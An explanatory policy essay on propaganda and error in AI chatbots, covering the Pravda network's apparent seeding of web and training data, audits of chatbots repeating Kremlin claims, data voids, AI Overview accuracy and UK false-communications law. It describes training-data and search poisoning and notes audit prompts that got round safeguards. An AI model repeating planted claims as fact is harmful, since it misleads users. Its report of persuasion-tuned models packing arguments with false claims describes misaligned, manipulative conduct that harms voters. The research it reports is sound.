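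The most closely studied source of such stories is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that some researchers believe exists mainly to influence AI systems.

### A publisher with almost no readers

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites publish only posts copied in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, counts just over 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 sites in 47 languages.

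Few people visit these sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested in early 2025 that the intended audience was AI, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). A chatbot could find the articles when it searches the web, or its developer could include them in its training data.

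The theory would explain why anyone publishes so much for so few readers, but there is little direct evidence of the motive. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists had thought of the idea, but not that TigerWeb was acting on it. NewsGuard also dates the network to April 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, so influencing chatbots was probably not its first purpose. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions another theory, that the network exists to impress Western observers with Russia's reach. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that it helps Russian news outlets get round sanctions. The network could have all of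 these aims.

The network's effect on training data is also uncertain. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research lab, DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, but each monthly edition contains roughly two billion items.

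DFRLab concludes that the articles will almost certainly skew future models. Its tests don't establish this, because the large open model it used was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the articles were published. The model did complete an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American bioweapons laboratories almost word for word. But it could not reproduce material from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. So a page in the archive may never be used to train a particular model, or may have little effect on it.

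There is better evidence that ordinary state media influences models. In six studies, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. Much state-controlled media is presumably meant for human readers, so a model can absorb a government's view without anyone trying to groom it.

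### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested how often chatbots repeated claims that the Pravda network had spread. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test and found a much smaller problem (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Carried out on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several smaller ones | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 |
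| Questions | 15 false claims, each tested with three styles of prompt | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked four times in Manchester and four times in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates in the two audits but repeated the falsehoods at very different rates. Much of that difference probably comes from the questions asked.

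Only one of NewsGuard's three prompt styles was neutral. Another assumed the claim was true and asked for details, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's social media app, which was never available in Ukraine. The third style imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues simply asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" They also included three broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

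The way answers were coded also affected the results. NewsGuard counted an answer as a failure if it repeated a claim but urged caution, while the later audit might have passed it. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That criticism is only partly fair, since NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is stronger.

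The later audit also left out the smaller chatbots, and NewsGuard's report was online by then, so a chatbot that searched for the claims could find a rebuttal. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because the audits differed in all these ways at once. NewsGuard's figure is closer to the result of a stress test, while the later one shows how chatbots respond when a curious person asks a plain question. Neither estimates how often ordinary users see Russian falsehoods.

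NewsGuard's 33% is also a poor measure of the network's own influence. The sites copy their material, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from Russian state media or Telegram. In the later audit, Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to the network.

### Data voids as an explanation

Alyukov and colleagues say data voids explain the links to the network. A data void is a topic with so little reliable material that a search returns mostly poor sources. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it also applies to chatbots that rely on them.

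The pattern of links fits this explanation. Alyukov and colleagues list no links to the network in answers to the three broad questions. All 34 answers that linked to the network were responses to five of the other ten questions, including one about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. Only four of these answers used the network to support a falsehood. The other 30 did not confirm the claim, but ten of them presented it as "conflicting reports" and only one warned that the Pravda site was known for disinformation.

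The effective sample is smaller than 416 answers. Copilot linked to the network in all eight of its answers to each of three questions, so those 24 answers are closer to three observations. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and acknowledge that they tested few claims and models. They cannot exclude hallucination as a cause, although they found no invented web addresses. Results also varied between models from the same company. In a small additional test, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers, while Grok-2 supported none.

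They also concede that a campaign could target data voids deliberately, but they doubt that the network does so, because it republishes well-known stories along with obscure ones. This argument is weak, because a publisher that copies everything will fill the voids without having to look for them. Propagandists can also create a void by inventing an event, such as the death of a pilot who never existed, because no reliable outlet will have covered it. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two audits don't contradict each other. This seems right, since propaganda can supply the falsehoods that chatbots repeat when they encounter a data void.

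### Newer tests

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

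On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The debunking rate in NewsGuard's first audit was only 48%, but the new test left out the prompts designed to produce misinformation and covered fewer chatbots, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

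The AI summaries above search results did worse, although they still debunked a majority of the narratives overall. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked them, while Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to. Bing displayed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. NPR also found that chatbots left falsehoods completely unchallenged less often than an ordinary page of search links did, while summaries did so more often than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

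Two other audits in 2026 were less reassuring. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The EU and the United States have sanctioned the foundation (Euronews, 2026). Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the foundation's aim, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning users about the source.

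In the newest audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses news sites, deliberately asked about data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, but that figure includes answers that named the Russian source and cautioned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. If only those count as failures, the rates fall to about 20% and 34% of all answers.

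One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer Mistral said yes, citing only Russia's defence ministry. Claude also repeated the ministry's claim, but told readers that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

### What an intent rule could reach

A chatbot's false answer about the Danish pilot is hard to classify because the classification depends on why TigerWeb republished the story. If TigerWeb wanted chatbots to repeat it, somebody intended the false answer, and the chatbot has delivered disinformation. If TigerWeb only wanted to get round sanctions, nobody intended the answer, and it is a model error. The user reads the same words either way, and the developer could have taken the same precautions. A rule for developers that depended on this distinction would require a court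 to establish the motives of people in occupied Crimea.

An intent rule makes more sense for the people who run the network. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. Sanctions can punish those responsible, but they have not stopped the sites from publishing. Based on CheckFirst's totals, the sites averaged almost 19,000 articles a day in 2025 and about 17,000 a day in 2026 up to late October.

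Even at the source, intent may be hard to prove for a particular story. The network copies so much that perhaps nobody at TigerWeb read that story. It would be easier to show that the company knowingly ran a propaganda operation than that it knew one story was false.

An intent rule would require almost nothing of developers, because they do not intend to spread Russian propaganda. Knowing about the network in general also does not give them notice of each false story. Robby Starbuck faces a similar difficulty in his case against Google, where a complaint about one invented crime may not give the company notice of the next.

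### What a sourcing rule would ask of developers

A sourcing rule would make developers and search companies take reasonable care over the material their systems use, whatever its authors intended. Some already do this voluntarily. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data of an open model for European languages. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to give state-controlled media less weight. FDD (2026) also proposes that the US government require the companies whose AI it buys to be transparent about citations.

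Filtering before training is worthwhile because later repairs may be incomplete. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that retraining a model on the truth corrected its direct answers but did not remove every effect of the falsehood on later decisions. The burden of filtering would fall mostly on smaller developers, who DFRLab says are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them carefully.

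Blocking known sites during web searches is easier, but its effect is limited. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited the network but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sites, and that the network keeps adding domains. Her employer, NewsGuard, sells AI companies debunks and lists of such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But GDI found much the same when it tested its own proposed remedy, a list of 191 blocked sites. The list removed almost all of them from Claude's search results, yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed (10 and 13 out of 34).

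Comparing an answer with the pages it cites, as the Munich judges expected Google to do, wouldn't help either. An answer based on the Pravda network would match the cited pages, because they contain the same falsehood.

A better sourcing rule would require the chatbot to state where a contested claim comes from and whether any independent source supports it. Claude's answer about Volnoye would comply, but Mistral's plain "yes" would not. The rule would also work in a data void, where a verifiability test can fail because there is no evidence available to show that a claim is false. A company can still check whether anyone outside Russian state media has reported the claim. Counting websites would not be enough, since dozens may have copied the same post.

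The warning would have to be prominent. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The first note of caution came in the sixth paragraph of Meta AI's answer.

This rule also carries less risk of censorship than a blacklist. If a government decided which foreign media chatbots could use, it could exclude accurate reporting it disliked. State media is also sometimes the right source, for example when a user wants to know what the Russian government claims. A duty to attribute would let the chatbot use the material but not present it as established fact.

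### Who would have to fill the data voids?

The third approach is to publish reliable information where it is missing. Some evidence suggests this works. In a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, some chatbots corrected their answers within days, often citing the charity's articles, though others kept giving wrong answers. The task is also smaller than the number of articles in the Pravda network suggests. NewsGuard had identified 207 provably false claims on the network by March 2025, and one good fact-check can answer thousands of copies of the same claim.

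It is much harder to say who should have the duty. Journalists and fact-checkers had no part in the falsehood, and a free country cannot order them to investigate every false story from Moscow. They also can't publish a rebuttal until they notice the story, and by then chatbots may already be repeating it. Governments could pay for more of this work, but users might reasonably distrust fact-checks that a government commissioned about its own conduct. Arm's-length funding for independent newsrooms would be safer, and AI companies could contribute, since their products depend on the results.

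The money would do the most good in languages with few reliable sources. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. A model adapted for a particular country is not necessarily safer. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models on Russian claims about the war. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the claims least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly.

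Companies can't be expected to fill every data void, but they could be required to tell users when they find one. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines display a warning when a query leads to a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots that use their results. Google already shows such warnings, though inconsistently. Developers would need to know that auditors won't penalise them for giving these warnings. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China falsehoods, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. An audit that treats every non-answer as a failure can't distinguish a chatbot that avoids a subject because of censorship from one that has searched and found nothing reliable.

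## Accuracy tests, and what research says about harm

The audits of the Pravda network tested stories that somebody had planted. Most false answers aren't planted, and the case for regulating them depends heavily on how many there are and how they affect people. In April 2026, newspapers reported that Google's AI Overviews were producing millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure is a generous extrapolation from one test and doesn't measure whether anyone was hurt, although its size makes the developer's intentions seem irrelevant.

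### How often Google's AI Overviews are wrong

The New York Times commissioned the test from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google moved Overviews from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The searches were questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built to test models on short facts. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct Overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

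Over the same period, the share of correct answers that included something the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. As a result, the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Oumi calls only those Overviews "trustworthy", which is a harsh standard because one unsupported detail disqualifies an Overview even if the detail is true. Oumi also compared each Overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, although Gemini may have used the rest of the page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked claims against the full text of the cited pages and found that 11% lacked support, compared with 33% in Oumi's test. The two studies used different searches, so the difference in method explains only part of the gap.

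In another respect, Oumi's test was lenient, because it graded only the answer to the question. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues examined contained about 13 separate claims each. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of these claims, or roughly one for every three Overviews. Some of these contradictions will be trivial, and sometimes the page will be wrong and the Overview right. Still, a test that scores one fact per Overview can miss mistakes in the other dozen or so claims.

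Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions don't resemble what people search for.

The first objection is the weakest, because AI judges can work well. Xu and colleagues used one, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model to judge support, and checked a small sample by hand. The sample included 25 accurate Overviews, which is too few to measure a judge's error rate to within a few percentage points.

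The complaint about wrong answers has more merit. Google prefers *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a version that its own researchers cut to 1,000 questions. They removed most of the others for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as overlapping sources. But they also dropped 101 of the 1,218 questions left at one stage, or 8%, because sources conflicted on the answers. Not all of those questions had wrong answers, but the figure is uncomfortably close to the 9% error rate that Oumi reported.

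Oumi answers that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three points of each other. This offers only limited reassurance, because the last step in making the new set was to leave models more room for improvement. Just before that step, resolving the doubtful questions had raised one Gemini model's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The real error rate for Overviews on SimpleQA could therefore be a few points below 9%.

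Google is also right that benchmark questions are unlike ordinary searches, but this doesn't only help its case. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that a question could enter SimpleQA only if GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had answered it wrongly, which makes the set unusually hard. Few people need to know what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, which an Overview got wrong by a year. But a question also had to have one indisputable answer that would never change. That rule excludes questions about who holds an office, when a registration deadline falls and what a new law allows, which chatbots often get wrong because their information is out of date.

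Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about real searches was "somewhat valid", but that outsiders have no better way to test the product than the ordinary search page. Google, which knows what people actually ask, could address the objection by letting independent auditors grade a random sample of real searches.

### From a percentage to errors per hour

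Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview and 9% were wrong, Google would give 51 million wrong answers an hour. TechSpot reported 57 million by rounding the error rate up to one in ten.

But not every search produces an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do, which lowers the total to 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues measured the share by running 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them.

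| Share of searches with an Overview | Share of Overviews that are wrong | Wrong Overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |

The last row uses an invented error rate to show what happens if everyday searches are much easier than SimpleQA. The 13.7% isn't a good estimate for all searches either, because more than half of the trending searches were about sport and many were only two or three words long. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. The total varies more than thirtyfold depending on the assumptions, and nobody outside Google can narrow it down much.

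Even the lowest of these totals mostly reflects how many people use Google. A careless chatbot with few users would produce fewer errors than a careful one with a billion. It therefore makes sense for a scale test to use the number of users to decide which companies have extra duties, and the error rate to judge whether they meet them.

A count also gives every error the same weight. Giving the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum counts as much as telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid the food they need.

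### What the public broadcasters counted

The most widely quoted figure for chatbots is much higher than Oumi's. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports that 45% of chatbot answers to news questions had at least one significant issue. For the study, which the EBU carried out with the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The 45% figure comes from the 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

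A "significant issue" could be something other than a falsehood. The most common kind was poor sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link that didn't support the claim, followed by accuracy issues (20%), including misquotations, and missing context (14%). Gemini raised the overall rate because 76% of its answers had a significant issue, mostly with sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three combined. All four had accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

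The 20% is the figure to compare with Oumi's 9%, and it includes some errors that SimpleQA cannot detect. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots named him as the current pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity wrongly said that surrogacy is prohibited by Czech law, which neither bans nor expressly permits it.

The study's design probably raised the overall figure because the prompts asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people ask for this, and it creates extra opportunities for sourcing mistakes. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work and are asking regulators to intervene. Neither point excuses basic factual errors, such as naming the wrong pope.

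Companies have since replaced the models, and results were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the first round had used paid versions of three of the four chatbots. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

### Why NewsGuard's results swing so much

NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, measures how often chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. It chooses ten claims for each round. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard tests each claim with the three styles of prompt from its Pravda audit (neutral, leading and malicious). Testing 11 chatbots this way produces 330 answers.

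| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The rate barely changed between August 2024 and July 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) also counts a refusal to answer as a failure. By that measure, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. They had started answering everything, so they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

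The January 2026 figure in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is close to the June 2025 figure, so there is no clear trend. NewsGuard tested again in May 2026 but left the rate out of its public summary.

With only ten claims in a round, the choice of claims greatly affects the results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. If NewsGuard happens to choose newer claims one month, the chatbots will do worse even if they haven't changed.

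A bigger problem with the combined rate, for anyone writing a rule, is that it mixes two failures with different remedies. Neutral prompts test whether an honest user will receive a false answer, which would be a model error, while malicious prompts test whether a liar can use the chatbot to produce disinformation. A company could reduce one failure without reducing the other, so regulators using such audits should ask for separate results.

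A single round of questions also can't show how stable an answer is. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Someone who relied on such an answer might miss out on money or lose a right.

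### Would people be better informed without the chatbot?

None of these figures is much use for judging harm without a comparison. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes.

NPR's propaganda test compared chatbots with search engines. Abu-Fadel reports that chatbots left a false narrative unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the relevant links on the first page of search results offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The gap may be smaller for most people, because NPR included Yandex, a Russian search engine, but no Russian chatbot. Even so, a chatbot with a worrying error rate can leave people better informed than the product it replaces, and in that case a rule that drove it off the market would do harm.

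How much harm AI errors do depends partly on whether people check the answers. With a page of links, they at least have to choose what to read. Chandler cites a Pew survey in which people who saw a Google AI Overview clicked one of its links in only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits where no Overview appeared. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

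The wording of an answer also affects whether people check it. In an experiment that Sap described to Ortiz, participants saw a trivia question and only the opening words of a response. Nearly 90% trusted the opening words when they expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when the words expressed doubt. People may be more careful when the stakes are higher, but the difference is large. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure" is probably much less harmful than the same answer stated flatly, but most accuracy tests would count them equally. The chatbots in the EBU study refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, and several broadcasters complained about their confident tone.

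Research on social media gives a more general reason to doubt large totals. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated among a small group with strong motives to look for it. A post with millions of views can sound alarming and still be a tiny share of what people see. Similarly, seven million wrong Overviews an hour would be about 1.2% of searches.

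The point about motives applies less well to Overviews, because people don't have to seek them out. An Overview appears above the results for anyone who types in a suitable question, so its errors reach people who are trying to find the truth and may have no existing view to compare it with. For that reason, model error could do more harm per reader than a conspiracy website whose visitors already agree with it. This is a plausible guess, but the available research hasn't measured how often people act on false Overviews.

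### Accurate headlines and vaccine refusal

Accuracy tests are based on the assumption that harm comes from false statements. The best evidence against this assumption is the study *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, *Science*, 2024).

The researchers first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how 130 headlines about vaccines affected willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. A single false headline reduced willingness by about 1.5 percentage points. But the effect depended mostly on whether a headline suggested that vaccines were dangerous, which true headlines could also do. The researchers then used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to estimate the effect of each of 13,206 links shared on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each estimate with the link's number of views.

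The links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more damaging per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the total for vaccine links. One accurate *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received around 55 million. Allen and colleagues estimate that flagged links lowered American Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged links that encouraged doubt lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

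Only very large errors would reverse a 46-fold difference, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiments measured intentions, which people don't always act on. The totals add up the effects of single headlines over many views, which may overstate the influence of the tenth similar story. Facebook was demoting flagged posts at the time, so their low view counts may be partly a result of that policy. The data also covered only links, not memes or videos.

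Verifiability is the worst of the three tests for a rule here, because it would leave the most harmful material alone. An intent test is little better, since the *Tribune*'s reporters presumably meant to inform people and many of those who shared the story were probably just worried. The 55 million views would meet a scale test, but acting on it would mean suppressing an accurate report about a matter that health officials were investigating. This is a good reason to accept some harm from true statements rather than regulate them.

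Chatbots differ somewhat from newspaper headlines because they can add the context a headline leaves out. If someone asks whether a doctor died after a vaccination, a chatbot can say yes and then explain how rare such deaths are and whether anyone has established a cause. An answer that stops at "yes" would pass any test of factual accuracy. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same weakness in chatbots that get their facts right but subtly lend support to conspiracy theories because they fail on context and judgement. Of the large audits, only the EBU's scores missing context separately.

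### When models become more persuasive

Some research also suggests that AI chatbots' errors can increase along with their influence. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI. The conversations covered 707 issues and used 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with those of people who had not.

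The researchers tested several factors that might make a model more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made little difference. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence.

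Many of those facts were wrong. The team checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker that they had compared with professional fact-checkers. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information lowered the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. The set-up designed for maximum persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

The experiments don't establish that people were persuaded because of the false claims. A model that has to produce twenty claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones, and a listener may be impressed by the number of claims. If so, removing the false ones might leave most of the persuasive effect in place. That would still be an improvement, because people would be changing their minds for better reasons.

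A 16-point effect is also unlikely in an election campaign. Participants were paid, whereas most voters would close the chat. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, less than half of the effect remained a month later. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were closer to ten points. The models again relied mainly on facts and evidence, and in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

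AI search summaries may influence people even when they aren't written to persuade. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which reading AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. Such a shift isn't harmful in itself, because accurate information should change some minds. But the experiment suggests that a mistake in a summary can affect more than a single belief.

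The persuasion experiments raise a problem for an intent test. Suppose a campaign asks a developer for the most convincing chatbot it can build, and the chatbot invents statistics. Nobody asked for false claims, and the campaign may sincerely believe in its cause. The claims are model errors, but they result from a choice somebody made to influence voters. A court would find no knowing falsehood. Recklessness fits better, at least now that these results are public, because a campaign that optimises for persuasion and never checks the claims is ignoring a known risk. Negligence would cover the same conduct without proof that anyone at the campaign had read the research.

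## Britain's false communications offence and Singapore's correction orders

Britain's main law against false messages punishes only people who know that what they are sending is false, so a campaign commits no offence under it if its chatbot generates false statistics and nobody checks them. In Singapore, a minister could order the same campaign to publish a correction, whether or not it knew the statistics were false. Australia's government proposed a law in 2024 that drew on both ideas, and withdrew it before the Senate could vote it down.

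### What a British prosecutor has to prove

Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* created the false communications offence, which has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant sent a message containing information they knew to be false, meant it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, and had no reasonable excuse. Posting online and sharing another person's post both count as sending.

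A person commits the offence only if they know the information is false. Suspecting that it is false, or never thinking to check, isn't enough. Parliament could have set a lower standard, as it did two sections later, where the offence of sending threats also covers people who are reckless about whether a reader will be frightened.

Even a deliberate lie falls outside section 179 unless the sender wants to hurt people. The audience can be anyone who would foreseeably see the message or a forwarded copy, so prosecutors need not identify a particular victim, but the harm has to be psychological or physical. Steve Kramer knew that the voice in his phone calls wasn't Biden's, yet a British court would probably acquit him of this offence, since losing a vote is neither kind of harm. (Fraud and election law cover some of the lies that section 179 leaves out.)

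The Act does not define "reasonable excuse", and few excuses seem available to someone who has knowingly lied to hurt people. Recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters are exempt, so a recognised newspaper could not commit the offence even by printing a malicious lie. The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, compared with five years for a threat.

*New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023* (Antoniou, 2024) describes internet trolls as one of the offence's intended targets. The offence replaced an older one that covered knowingly false messages sent to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", and it requires a more serious kind of harm. Higson-Bliss, a legal academic at Keele University, argues that the new provisions won't fix many of the problems critics found in the old ones.

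### The false claims after the Southport attack

Britain's false communications offence had been in force for six months when, on 29 July 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He was born in Cardiff, but within hours people were posting that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Riots followed in several towns.

The false communications offence was of little use against most of those who spread the claim, because many of them believed it. The best-known conviction from that week rested on a different law. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Childminder admits inciting racial hatred over social media post* describes how Lucy Connolly came across the false story and posted on X calling for people to set fire to hotels housing immigrants. A court jailed her for two years and seven months for inciting racial hatred, which would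 have been a crime even if the story had been true.

Police in Cheshire arrested a woman on suspicion of false communications, among other things, over a post that gave a false name for the attacker. They released her without charge for lack of evidence. A court jailed a man in Derby for three months after he broadcast himself on TikTok claiming to be running for his life from rioters. He was much easier to convict because he knew that nobody was chasing him. When someone posts a rumour about a stranger, prosecutors have to find out what the sender believed, and the post is usually the only evidence.

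Charges under section 179 have been fairly rare. The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against the offence, cites figures that *The Telegraph* obtained under freedom of information law. Of 292 people charged under the Act's new communications offences, 23 were accused of sending false communications. The total of 67 convictions covers all the offences, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 23 were found guilty.

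### How the offence becomes a duty for platforms

The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, meaning content that amounts to a criminal offence, and these duties have been in force since March 2025, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026). The Act does not require platforms to remove posts just because they are false. Social media companies must take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it, and search companies must reduce the risk that users come across it.

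A platform can't hold a trial, so section 192 of the Act sets a lower standard of proof. The platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. For a false communication, it needs reasonable grounds to infer that the poster knew the claim was false and intended to cause harm.

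The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the regulator, states that the false communications offence does not cover untrue information posted by someone who believes it, and that even a knowing attempt to mislead is legal unless the poster intends harm. Ofcom expects companies to find it "challenging" to make these judgements from the content alone, and gives no examples because so much depends on context.

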